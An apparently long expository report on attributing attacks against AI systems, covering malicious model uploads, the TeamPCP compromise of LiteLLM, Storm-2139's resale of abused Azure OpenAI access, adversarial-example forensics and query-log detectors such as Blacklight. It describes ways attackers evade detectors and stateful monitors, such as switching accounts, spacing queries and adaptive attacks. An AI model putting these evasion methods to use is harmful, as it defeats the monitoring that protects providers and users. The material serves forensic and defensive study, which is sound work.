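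Two of the other addresses belong to Hetzner, a German hosting company. NSFOCUS linked one of them to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, between 2017 and 2019. That record is too old to be strong evidence against star23.

JFrog thought the authors might be researchers because of the research network and because the page for baller13 warned people not to download it. But the code opened a working connection to a real address, and users had reported another star23 model as dangerous. JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day without anyone sending a command, and JFrog did not identify the authors.

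JFrog had found about 100 models with harmful code by then, but it noted that most uploads that look malicious come from researchers and bug bounty hunters. An analyst should therefore give the innocent explanation a substantial prior probability.

### Indicators designed for AI files

In addition to the usual hashes and addresses, Krawczyk and colleagues propose new indicators such as suspicious model weights (parameters), unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts. Because exact hashes stop matching after small changes to a file, they also suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes.

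Suppose a program reduces three models to the codes 10110010, 10110110 and 01001101. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ. It is 1 for the first two codes and 8 for the first and third. An analyst could find modified copies of a known malicious model by searching a large database for codes within a short distance of that model's code.

The codes could represent a model's weights, its structure, its tokenizer (the part that splits text into fragments) or the data behind it. Some of the methods Krawczyk and colleagues consider, such as TLSH, come from malware analysis, while others train a neural network to produce the codes. The researchers do not test the methods on malicious models, and they leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future work.

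A malicious program added to a model file may be only a few kilobytes long, while the weights of a large model take up many gigabytes. A similarity hash of the whole file would therefore be almost the same for the malicious version and the original. Analysts would have to compare the attacker's addition on its own.

Another difficulty is that developers build many models by adapting the same few public ones, so two malicious models may have similar weights because their makers started from the same download. Suppose a suspect always adapts a particular public model, and so do 40% of the other people who upload malicious models. The likelihood ratio for a match is then only 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. Similarity hashing could therefore be poor at identifying who made a file even if it is good at finding related files. To connect the makers, an investigator would need another link between them, such as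 a shared server, payment or login record.

### The attack on LiteLLM

A much larger case in 2026 involved LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to more than 100 language models. A LiteLLM server may hold a company's access keys for several AI providers, so it is valuable even to a thief with no interest in the models themselves.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws. In late February 2026 an intruder stole an access token from Trivy's automated build system. Otto (2026) reports in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* that Trivy's developer replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March a criminal group calling itself TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system ran it, and the malware stole the token that LiteLLM's developers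 used to publish on PyPI, the main public source of Python software.

On 24 March the attackers used this token to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 13 minutes apart. A bug in their code made computers crash, which led a researcher to the malware. PyPI withdrew both versions about three hours after their release. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attackers collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026).

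Trend Micro linked the campaign's attacks by their shared tools and infrastructure. The malware in Trivy and in KICS, another security scanner, encrypted stolen data with the same public key. Only someone with the matching private key can read that data, so another criminal who copied the public key to frame TeamPCP would have been unable to read what they stole. The LiteLLM malware contacted the same domain as the KICS malware and packed its stolen data into an archive with the same name, "tpcp.tar.gz". An impostor could easily copy the archive name, but would need access to the domain to control infected computers through it.

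Trend Micro also found that two of the campaign's servers responded identically to a series of test connections, and took this as proof that one operator controlled both. The responses were consistent with AdaptixC2, an open-source program for controlling hacked computers. Since other attackers can install the same program, the match is weaker evidence than Trend Micro suggests.

It was harder to say what kind of attacker TeamPCP was. Some public reports confidently blamed North Korea. Trend Micro used analysis of competing hypotheses to compare three candidates and concluded, with moderate confidence, that TeamPCP was a small criminal team familiar with Western culture. The code contained an English internet joke, and the attackers had dated some files 26 October 1985, a reference to the film *Back to the Future*. An impostor could have planted both clues. The victims were better evidence,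 because they were commercial firms in many countries, with plenty of passwords and payment data to sell and little obvious value to a spy. A component that wiped computers in Iran did not fit this explanation well. Trend Micro considered whether it pointed to a Russian criminal hostile to Iran, a false flag, or the involvement of more than one party.

Trend Micro concluded that the group had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure, and that LiteLLM was a victim because it used Trivy. Google Cloud, which tracks the group as UNC6780, says it has begun to target AI. Analysts who use the choice of victim as evidence of motive need to know which account is right.

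### From TeamPCP to two suspects

*New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, August 2026) connected TeamPCP with attacks the previous year on Ray, software that spreads AI work across many computers. Hacked Ray systems had opened reverse shells to a particular network address until 2 November 2025, and another did so on 16 November. Records from GitLab, a code-hosting site, showed that an account holding the attackers' scripts had logged in from that address between 2 and 4 November. The dates are so close together that the address is unlikely to have passed from one customer to another. In July 2025 a hacked Ray system had also downloaded malware from a domain that TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed as its official website.

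Lumelsky and Elbaz traced similar scripts and servers back to 2020, but they could not determine whether the same people were responsible throughout or TeamPCP had worked closely with an older group.

On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a total of 14 offences. Police allege that both belonged to TeamPCP. The men were about 15 and 17 in 2020, so even if the allegation is true, there is reason to be cautious about crediting them with the group's whole history.

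Otto describes how the security company Flare traced one of the suspects. Starting from a GitHub alias, its researchers found an account under a real name on a bug-bounty site, and a profile listing a domain that appeared in the Ray attacks. They then used a password linked to a school email address to find more of his accounts through databases of leaked credentials. One was a gaming profile with a picture of a cat in front of several monitors, and the same picture appeared on a TeamPCP account on Telegram. Flare concluded with high confidence that he ran the group. At the police press conference, transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an Australian officer said that information from threat-intelligence companies had "proved crucial".

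Identifying two suspects does not establish who carried out each attack. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP was a community of skilled individuals rather than a crew with a single operator. In May 2026 the source code of Shai-Hulud, the group's self-spreading malware, appeared online. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 for the largest attack using it. After that, finding Shai-Hulud in a network was much weaker evidence that TeamPCP's own members had broken in.

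### Stolen keys and a lawsuit

When an attacker uses a customer's stolen key to reach a hosted model, the provider's records point first to that customer. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes such a case. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials exposed on public websites. Its members used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

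Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who generated the images. One abusive request could therefore involve an innocent account holder and several people with different degrees of responsibility.

teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports that Microsoft discovered the activity in July 2024. In December it sued ten unidentified "John Does" in a US federal court in Virginia. The court kept the complaint secret until mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, and allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. One purpose of the seizure was to gather evidence and identify the people involved.

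The lawsuit also prompted the network's members to speculate about who the John Does were, in channels that Microsoft was monitoring. According to one post, a member known as "Fiz" had exposed his real first name on two coding sites. Another post linked to a matching LinkedIn profile. People, including some suspected members, emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others in the network.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Tips from people trying to shift blame are unreliable unless other evidence supports them, and Microsoft does not explain how much each source contributed. Still, the court order and its aftermath gave Microsoft information it could not have found in its own query logs.

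### An insider at ByteDance

Threat intelligence is less useful against insiders, who may have no earlier attacks to compare with the current one and may not need malware or hidden servers. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. ByteDance denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. It later sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

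An employer in this position starts with a list of people who had access. It can compare login records with the history of changes to the training code, and check whether training runs failed when a particular person's changes took effect. These records may identify an account within hours. The employer still has to show that the account's owner was using it and that the changes were deliberate, since a careless change can also ruin a training run.

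### What the catalogues record

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems. It describes attackers' tactics and techniques, from gathering information about a model to stealing or corrupting it, and includes case studies. Krawczyk and colleagues consider it one of the two most mature and reliable sources for AI threat intelligence.

As of 2025, ATLAS had no equivalent of ATT&CK's group profiles, which describe a single actor's activity across incidents. Its case studies could name the actor in an individual incident. An analyst could look up techniques for poisoning a model, but not which groups had used them.

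There may also be too few cases to build useful profiles. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine-learning systems. Only 26 came from real-world incidents in ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database, while 55 came from academic papers. Researchers' demonstrations show that a technique is possible, but not which criminals prefer it.

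The AI Incident Database is larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but its purpose is to document harm. Its standard fields include the organisation that operated the AI system and the people harmed, but there is no separate field for an attacker. Many of its incidents have no attacker, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The AI Vulnerability Database, which Krawczyk and colleagues also reviewed, had only 40 public vulnerabilities and 10 public reports. One report concerns a model whose output for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country named.

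This gap matters less for conventional intrusions because analysts can use the older catalogues. Trend Micro described the LiteLLM attack entirely with techniques from ATT&CK, including stealing credentials from files and installing a hidden service.

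## What a manipulated input reveals about the tools that made it

After an evasion attack, investigators may have only the input that fooled the model, without the servers, files or account records that helped to identify the TeamPCP suspects. Toolchain recovery is an attempt to identify the tools used to make that input. Researchers can often identify the attack algorithm in laboratory tests, but knowing the algorithm usually does little to narrow down the suspects.

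### How an attack algorithm leaves a pattern

Most of this research concerns photographs. A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each number rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to make an adversarial example in a single step. Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, write it as

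x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x; θ), u)).

Here x is the original image, x′ is the manipulated one, h is the model, θ is its parameters and u is the correct label. The loss, ℓ, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero), and ε sets the size of the change.

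Suppose three pixels have brightness 120, 45 and 200, and their gradient entries are 0.8, −0.003 and 0.1. With ε = 2, FGSM changes them to 122, 43 and 202. The second pixel changes as much as the first, although it has far less effect on the model's error. The perturbation, which is the difference between the manipulated image and the original, therefore consists almost entirely of +2s and −2s. An analyst who had the original photograph could subtract it from the manipulated image and easily recognise FGSM.

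Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image in small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and cutting back any change that exceeds a limit. A pixel may get brighter in one step and darker in the next, so the final changes take many values within that limit. The Carlini & Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that makes the model give the wrong label. DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two labels lies and pushes the image just across it. C&W and DeepFool are hard to tell apart because both produce faint perturbations fitted to the individual image. A universal attack is easier to recognise because it adds the same perturbation to many images.

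The pattern also depends on how the attacker limits the change. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change.

### The first experiments

In July 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED). According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), the first phase would produce algorithms that identify attack tools automatically, and the second would build databases of those tools. The programme covered faked video, audio and text as well as adversarial examples. DARPA gave the example of an intelligence analyst watching a video in which somebody has changed a person's identity to misdirect attribution. Software would isolate the altered part and check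 it for characteristics of known deepfake algorithms. On the programme's web page, *RED*, DARPA claims only that recovering the tools "may aid in identifying an adversary".

Dotter and colleagues, at MITRE, ran one of the earliest tests of the idea. They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, on two sets of images, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They attacked each classifier with three algorithms, FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, using a public toolkit called CleverHans, and kept only the sets of images that fooled it. They then trained a separate neural network to identify which algorithm had produced a manipulated image, a task where random guessing would be right one time in three.

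| Images and limits | Attacks on AlexNet | Attacks on VGG16 | Attacks on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all three attacks with L2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W with L2, the others with L∞ | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, all three attacks with L2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| MNIST, C&W with L2, the others with L∞ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The averages hide large differences between the algorithms. In the L2 test on CIFAR-10, the network recognised 97–99% of FGSM images but only 30% of the C&W images made with VGG16, slightly worse than guessing. In the mixed test it recognised 10% of the DeepFool images made with VGG16. Mixing the limits made the task harder on CIFAR-10 but almost trivial on MNIST. Dotter and colleagues left explaining the difference between the two datasets to future work, so it is hard to predict how well the method would work on a third.

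The network could also identify which classifier the attacker had used, with accuracy of 0.50–0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84–1.00 on MNIST. The attack's settings were much harder to identify. For DeepFool with an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.32–0.33, no better than guessing. For FGSM with an L∞ limit, it was about 0.70 on CIFAR-10 but 0.32 on MNIST.

It is also unclear what the network learned, and it may only have measured how strong each perturbation was. Dotter and colleagues tried to check this by comparing images with similar amounts of change, but the groups were too unequal in size to support a conclusion. If strength was the main clue, an attacker could make one tool look like another by adjusting a setting.

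### Separating the perturbation from the photograph

An investigator rarely has the original photograph to subtract from the manipulated one, which would isolate the perturbation. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into five attack types and a "clean" category. Given only the image, the network was right 57.5% of the time and correctly labelled only 12% of the clean images. When it was also given the true perturbation, its accuracy rose to 94.2%.

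They then trained another network to reconstruct the clean image, and estimated the perturbation by subtracting the reconstruction from the manipulated image. The estimate worked as well as the true perturbation on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection with 200 kinds of object, accuracy was 85.5% with the estimate and 95.7% with the true perturbation. A much simpler method may be enough. Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, estimated the perturbation using JPEG compression and identified the attack and its parameters with 85% accuracy.

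Another approach, from image forensics, is to count how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a perturbation makes them differ more. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) compared this method with a high-pass filter, which brings out fine detail, and with giving the classifying network the unprocessed image. They used each method to sort images into five groups, one for untouched images and one for each combination of attack (FGSM or PGD) and attacked network (VGG16 or ResNet50). The methods scored between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

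Of the three methods tested, counting neighbours was the best at distinguishing FGSM, PGD and untouched images, but it often picked the wrong source model. It attributed three-quarters of the faintest FGSM images made with VGG16 to ResNet50. All three methods were also poor at estimating how many steps PGD had taken, with a typical error of 3.4 to 4.2 when the true number was 8, 12 or 16. If those three values were equally common, always guessing 12 would have given an error of about 3.3.

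### Faint attacks and unfamiliar ones

Some later results look much better. Guo and colleagues tested three algorithms, five source models and 20 strength settings on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their system identified the algorithm 99.8% of the time and the model 97.8%. But for FGSM and PGD, the settings allowed each pixel value to change by between 10 and 200 levels out of 255, and half of them allowed changes of more than 100. A person would easily notice changes that large, so the attacker could no longer hide the manipulation.

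Identification is considerably more accurate when the attack is stronger. In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) identified 74.9% of FGSM images at a strength of 2 levels and 94.5% at 16. An attacker who keeps the change small to escape notice therefore makes the tool harder to identify. C&W is particularly difficult to identify because it minimises the change. In a preliminary experiment, Guo and colleagues used one network to identify the algorithm, model and strength together, from 300 possible combinations. It got all three right for 94% of FGSM images, 63% of PGD images and 26% of C&W images.

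Ambati and colleagues also used a wider range of attacks, with more than 180,000 images from 13 algorithms. Their system identified the correct algorithm 80.1% of the time. Blurring, random noise and universal attacks were easy to recognise, but the system confused C&W with DeepFool and a similar algorithm called NewtonFool. It was also less reliable on the Boundary attack, which takes a random walk along the border between two labels and leaves no consistent pattern.

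They then tested the system on inputs made by algorithms it had not seen in training. It only had to identify which of three broad families each algorithm belonged to, and it was right 57.2% of the time. This test is closer to a real investigation, because an attacker may use a tool that is missing from the training collection.

### Traces of the surrogate model

If the attacker prepared the image on a surrogate model, that model could be a more distinctive clue than a public algorithm, especially if the attacker trained it privately. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether an adversarial example reveals features of the model used to make it. They looked at the kernel size (the size of the pixel patch a layer processes at once), the activation function (the formula that sets each unit's output) and the proportion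 of parameters set to zero. In the following tests on CIFAR-10, each feature had three possible values, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Attack | From the image alone | With an estimated perturbation | With the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD, L∞ | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| C&W | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| Square, L∞ | 39% | 44% | 44% |

The C&W row shows how much an investigator loses by not having the original image. The Square attack, by contrast, tries random changes and keeps those that work. Because it never uses the model's gradient, even the exact perturbation contains little information about the model's design.

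Yao and colleagues also generated PGD attacks on 27 variants of one type of network and tested them on the other variants. The attacks that transferred easily between models were the hardest to trace to the right source model, because the two models' gradients were similar. This is a problem for attribution, since an attacker who uses a surrogate model needs the attack to transfer. The experiment covered only one attack method and one type of network, but the explanation should apply more widely.

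### Manipulated text

Edits to text are visible, and a tool that misspells words leaves different traces from one that substitutes synonyms. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) used twelve attack methods to produce 1.5 million altered texts that fooled classifiers of sentiment or abusive language. One film review read "the acting is amateurish". One method changed the last word to "amateirish", another to "aateurish" and a third to "enthusiastic", and each change switched the review's classification from negative to positive.

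A baseline system correctly detected whether a text had been attacked 91.7% of the time, but it correctly identified the method only 66.7% of the time. Judging from the examples, the second task may be harder because several methods introduce misspellings, some of which a careless typist could also make.

The third edit also made the review positive, so the classifier's new answer was right. Human raters found that only about half of the altered sentiment texts kept their original meaning, compared with about 81% of the altered abusive texts. A phisher or an abusive commenter needs the message to keep its meaning, so some edits that succeed in the laboratory would be useless in practice.

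All the attacks came from two public toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack. Asthana and colleagues chose them because they assumed many attackers will use whatever is most convenient. If they are right, investigators can collect examples of the likely tools in advance, but many attackers will use the same ones.

### From the tool to the actor

Suppose a suspect uses a particular public tool in 90% of its attacks and other attackers use it in 60% of theirs. A classifier recognises the tool's output 70% of the time, and mistakenly gives the same label to 15% of inputs made with other tools. The probability that an input from each source will receive the label is:

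- Suspect: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645
- Other attackers: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48

The likelihood ratio is 0.645 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.34. If the analyst initially gave the suspect a 10% chance of being responsible, the label raises that chance to only 13%.

A better classifier would hardly help. Even a perfect one would give a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which would raise the probability to 14%. Fifty images from the same attack might establish which tool made them, but if the attacker had used one tool throughout, the ratio would still be no more than 1.5. Analysts also lack measured figures to replace the invented 90% and 60%, because ATLAS had no profiles of groups' habits as of 2025.

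The calculation also depends on there having been an attack. Dotter and colleagues assumed that somebody had already identified each input as malicious. Some other researchers included clean images in their tests. Even the best of Goebel and colleagues' three methods labeled about 6% of clean images as attacks. If one image in 1,000 were a real attack, a system with that error rate would wrongly label about 60 clean images for every attack it received. Guo and colleagues also included clean images and reported much better results, but again their perturbations were often very strong.

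A classifier also needs an "unknown" category for tools it does not recognise. Dotter and colleagues' classifier had none, so it would have assigned any new algorithm to one of the three it covered. In the example above, these misclassifications would raise the error rate above 15% and further weaken the evidence.

An input might reveal something about the attacker as well as the tool, although the proof by Choi and colleagues implies that an attacker's knowledge, abilities and aims are hard to separate. For example, a phisher who changes the links in a message but not the wording may believe that the filter ignores wording, or may need the exact words to deceive the victim.

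Choi and colleagues' method searches for a hypothetical attacker who would have made the same changes to the input. For linear models, the attackers it found reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often differed from the real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess, the method's score for inferring the attacker's capabilities fell from 1.00 with two input features to 0.07 with 16, even though the researchers had given it part of the answer.

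The method did better on more complex classifiers, where the best attack varies from one input to the next. In tests on artificial data, it recovered the attacker's aims and capabilities almost completely. It was much worse at recovering what the attacker believed about the model, scoring about 0.5 with either 1,000 or 5,000 attacks.

In most of the tests where knowing the true attacker would have improved the defence, a defence built against the inferred attacker still achieved about 90–100% of that improvement. An investigator who wants to name the attacker has to rule out the other candidates, which a defender preparing for the next attack doesn't need to do.

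### Imitating another attacker's tool

The simplest way to imitate another attacker's tool is to download and run it. The tool itself then produces the pattern, so there is no mismatch like the one that exposed the false flag in Olympic Destroyer.

An attacker could also keep a preferred tool and try to disguise its output from the classifier that identifies tools, since that classifier is itself a learned model. Dotter and colleagues warned that an attacker with access to their classifier might craft images to defeat it, and that an image prepared on several models at once could carry mixed traces, but they did not test either possibility.

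*SPRINT* (2025) studies a similar problem with AI-generated pictures. It tests how well detectors identify which model generated a picture when an attacker has altered the picture to defeat them. In the strongest test, the attacker knows how the detector works. In another, the attacker has only a collection of images, trains a surrogate detector on them and uses its gradients to alter the picture. Keeping a detector secret may therefore not be enough to protect it.

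Disguising an adversarial example makes it harder to produce, since the image must fool both the victim's classifier and the investigator's while still looking normal. To frame another actor, the forger must also know which tool that actor uses. This is easy to guess if most attackers use the same few tools, but then a successful forgery adds little evidence against the actor being framed.

### How attackers evade models in practice

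Toolchain recovery is useful only if attackers use these algorithms, and there is little sign that they do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, concludes that "actual attackers use simple tactics". Its evidence includes the 100 evasive phishing pages described earlier, and it also analyses entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* introduces a related talk in which two of the researchers describe 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

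Later work on network intrusion detectors, which examine traffic for signs of an attack, supports this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one. An outsider normally cannot see the detector's parameters or send it test queries. The features it measures also depend on one another. An attacker who makes packets larger, for example, also changes the total amount of data sent, so a change calculated from the gradient may be impossible to make. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

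An attacker can also automate the search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the most successful one at each step. Yao and colleagues' results for the Square attack suggest that this kind of search would reveal very little about any surrogate the attacker used. The attacker might leave better evidence in the victim's query logs.

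Public collections of incidents can make algorithmic attacks seem more common than they are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. One category is attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against real commercial systems. It may be unclear who would want to attack a system this way in real life.

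Some attackers may use gradients even though no cases are known, since a victim might never notice a successful attack with an invisible perturbation, or might mistake it for an ordinary error. The evidence on attackers' methods is strongest for phishing, where researchers have examined pages that real attackers built. It is a weaker guide to targets such as face recognition or military image analysis, where an attacker may have more reason to use a sophisticated method.

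In most phishing cases, investigators do not need to recover the toolchain, because they have the page's domain name, hosting company and source code. The evasion trick may also help link incidents if few other attackers use it.

### When a rare tool would be better evidence

The 13% result depends on the tool being popular. A tool that only one group uses would be much stronger evidence. According to Route Fifty, DARPA similarly expected in its original announcement that a modified public tool would indicate an attacker with some skill, and that an entirely unfamiliar one would indicate high skill and perhaps significant resources. That inference was more reasonable in 2020, before AI made sophistication much weaker evidence of who is behind an attack.

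A custom tool could still link an attack to a particular suspect. Suppose a private attack algorithm, like the private implant in the earlier example, appears in 50% of the suspect's operations and 1% of other attackers'. If investigators could recognise it perfectly, finding it would again raise a 10% prior to about 85%.

The classifier's mistakes now matter far more than they did for the popular tool. If it recognises the private algorithm 70% of the time and wrongly gives that label to 15% of other inputs, the ratio is only about 2.7 and the probability rises to 23%. Most of the labels given to other attackers' inputs would be mistakes. Reducing the 15% error rate to 1% would raise the ratio to about 21 and the probability to 70%. Researchers who want to support attribution should report how often their systems confuse common tools with rare ones, because high average accuracy can hide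 these errors.

Investigators would also need examples of the private algorithm's output from earlier attacks they had already linked to the suspect. For an unfamiliar tool, they could start by looking for other inputs with the same pattern. DARPA's long-term goal was software that could learn a new pattern from very few attacks and automatically group similar attacks. Ambati and colleagues propose a way to add new attacks to their system from a few examples, but they still found unseen attacks hard to distinguish. If such methods became reliable, a rare pattern could help analysts build an activity cluster before they had a suspect.

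## Tracing evasion through query logs and marked model copies

A manipulated input rarely shows who made it, but the company that runs the model may have other evidence. An attacker who tests drafts against the model leaves queries in the company's logs. If each customer has a slightly different copy of the model, the input may also show which copy the attacker practised on. Either kind of evidence can lead investigators to an account, which they can then compare with payments, logins and network addresses.

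### Why probing produces near-identical queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model cannot calculate its gradient, but can estimate it from the model's answers. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a photograph shows a cat. If the attacker brightens a few pixels, the confidence falls to 88%. If the attacker darkens them, it rises to 92%, so brightening those pixels moves the classifier towards an error.

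Each answer from the model reveals very little, so a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual cycle. The attacker submits many versions of an image with different random noise, combines the answers to estimate the gradient, and moves the image a step in that direction. Many attacks then search for the point where the model's label changes and start the next round from there.

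The final image in an evasion attack has to look like the original, so many of the attacker's queries closely resemble each other. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) found that the average distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than between random pairs of ordinary photographs.

### Similarity fingerprints

Blacklight detects these attacks by giving each query a fingerprint and comparing it with the fingerprints of earlier queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. Blacklight rounds them coarsely, so that 121 and 123, for example, usually become the same value. It then hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values, 3,053 runs in all, and keeps the 50 numerically highest hashes as the fingerprint.

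Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so two nearly identical images usually have nearly identical fingerprints. Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those of any one earlier query. Before rounding, Blacklight adds a secret random number to each brightness value, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out which small changes will alter the hashes.

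In tests of eight attacks on four sets of images, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries. The attack that took longest to detect required 18 to 42 queries. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It also flagged 0.37% of a million ordinary photographs and 1.74% of video frames.

Li, Shan and colleagues adapted the method to text and tested it on a classifier of film reviews. The adapted method detected three kinds of attack at the second query on average, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. That rate could be much higher for the mail-security firm, because thousands of people may receive the same newsletter or phishing email and several may submit it for a score, whereas film reviews differ from one another.

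### From similar queries to linked accounts

An earlier system, Stateful Detection, compared only queries from the same account. Li, Shan and colleagues show how an attacker could defeat it by opening a new account after each detection. In their example, the system rejected six of the attacker's 328 queries, and the 322 it answered were enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who found out that the system bans an account after about 50 queries could also send just 30 from each and complete the attack with eleven accounts.

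Blacklight compares each query with those from every account, so switching accounts does not hide the similarity. An investigator could use the same comparison to find accounts run by the same attacker. Blacklight is designed to reject queries and does not record who sent them, so the company would have to store an account name with each query's fingerprint.

A single shared input is weak evidence that two accounts are connected if both users could have obtained it elsewhere. A sequence of edits that continues from one account to the other can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the user of account A submits 30 drafts of a phishing email to the mail-security firm and finds that replacing "invoice" with "statement" and moving a link both lower the score. Account B's first draft contains both changes, and its user continues editing from there. Whoever used B apparently knew what A's user had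 learned. An innocent customer might submit the same email, but would have little reason to continue the experiment. The two accounts could still belong to different people who share drafts, or to customers whose passwords somebody has stolen.

Attackers can adapt to similarity detection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes an attack that uses rejected queries to determine how different the next ones need to be. It succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against a similar system called PIHA.

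One detection system links each new query to the most similar earlier ones to form a graph. An attack produces a branching tree, as the attacker sends a cluster of test queries around one image, moves a step forward, and then sends another cluster. Ordinary queries are more scattered. An adaptive attack succeeded only 4% of the time against this system, which flagged 0.04% of ordinary queries.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also analyse the order of the queries. An attacker chooses each query based on the model's last answer, which leaves a pattern in the model's confidence scores. This distinguishes an attack from innocent queries that look alike, such as successive frames from a security camera, which do not depend on the model's answers. Their system detected up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly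 flagged at most 6% of innocent ones, compared with 42% for an earlier system.

A 6% error rate may be acceptable for deciding which logs to examine, but an alarm alone is poor grounds for accusing a customer. Li, Shan and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries instead of banning accounts partly because mistakes would then do less harm. These error rates are also for detecting attacks, and the rate for linking two accounts to one operator could be quite different.

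### Keeping the evidence long enough

An attacker can also spread queries over time. Blacklight periodically deletes its stored fingerprints, for example once a day, so an attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next deletion. In an earlier version of the *Blacklight* paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the fastest of five attacks would need 1,092 deletions on average, which would take about three years with daily deletion.

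Deleting the fingerprints may do little to help an attacker finish, but it destroys evidence. If the mail-security firm saw odd queries in March and successful phishing in June, it would have nothing left to compare. A million fingerprints take up only about 2 gigabytes, so storage is not the main obstacle. But Blacklight also changes its secret random numbers when it deletes the old fingerprints, so fingerprints from March and June would not match even for identical messages. The firm would need to keep either the original messages or the old random numbers along with the fingerprints. Keeping the messages would be more useful to an investigator, but it would mean storing customers' private mail for months.

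### A different copy for each customer

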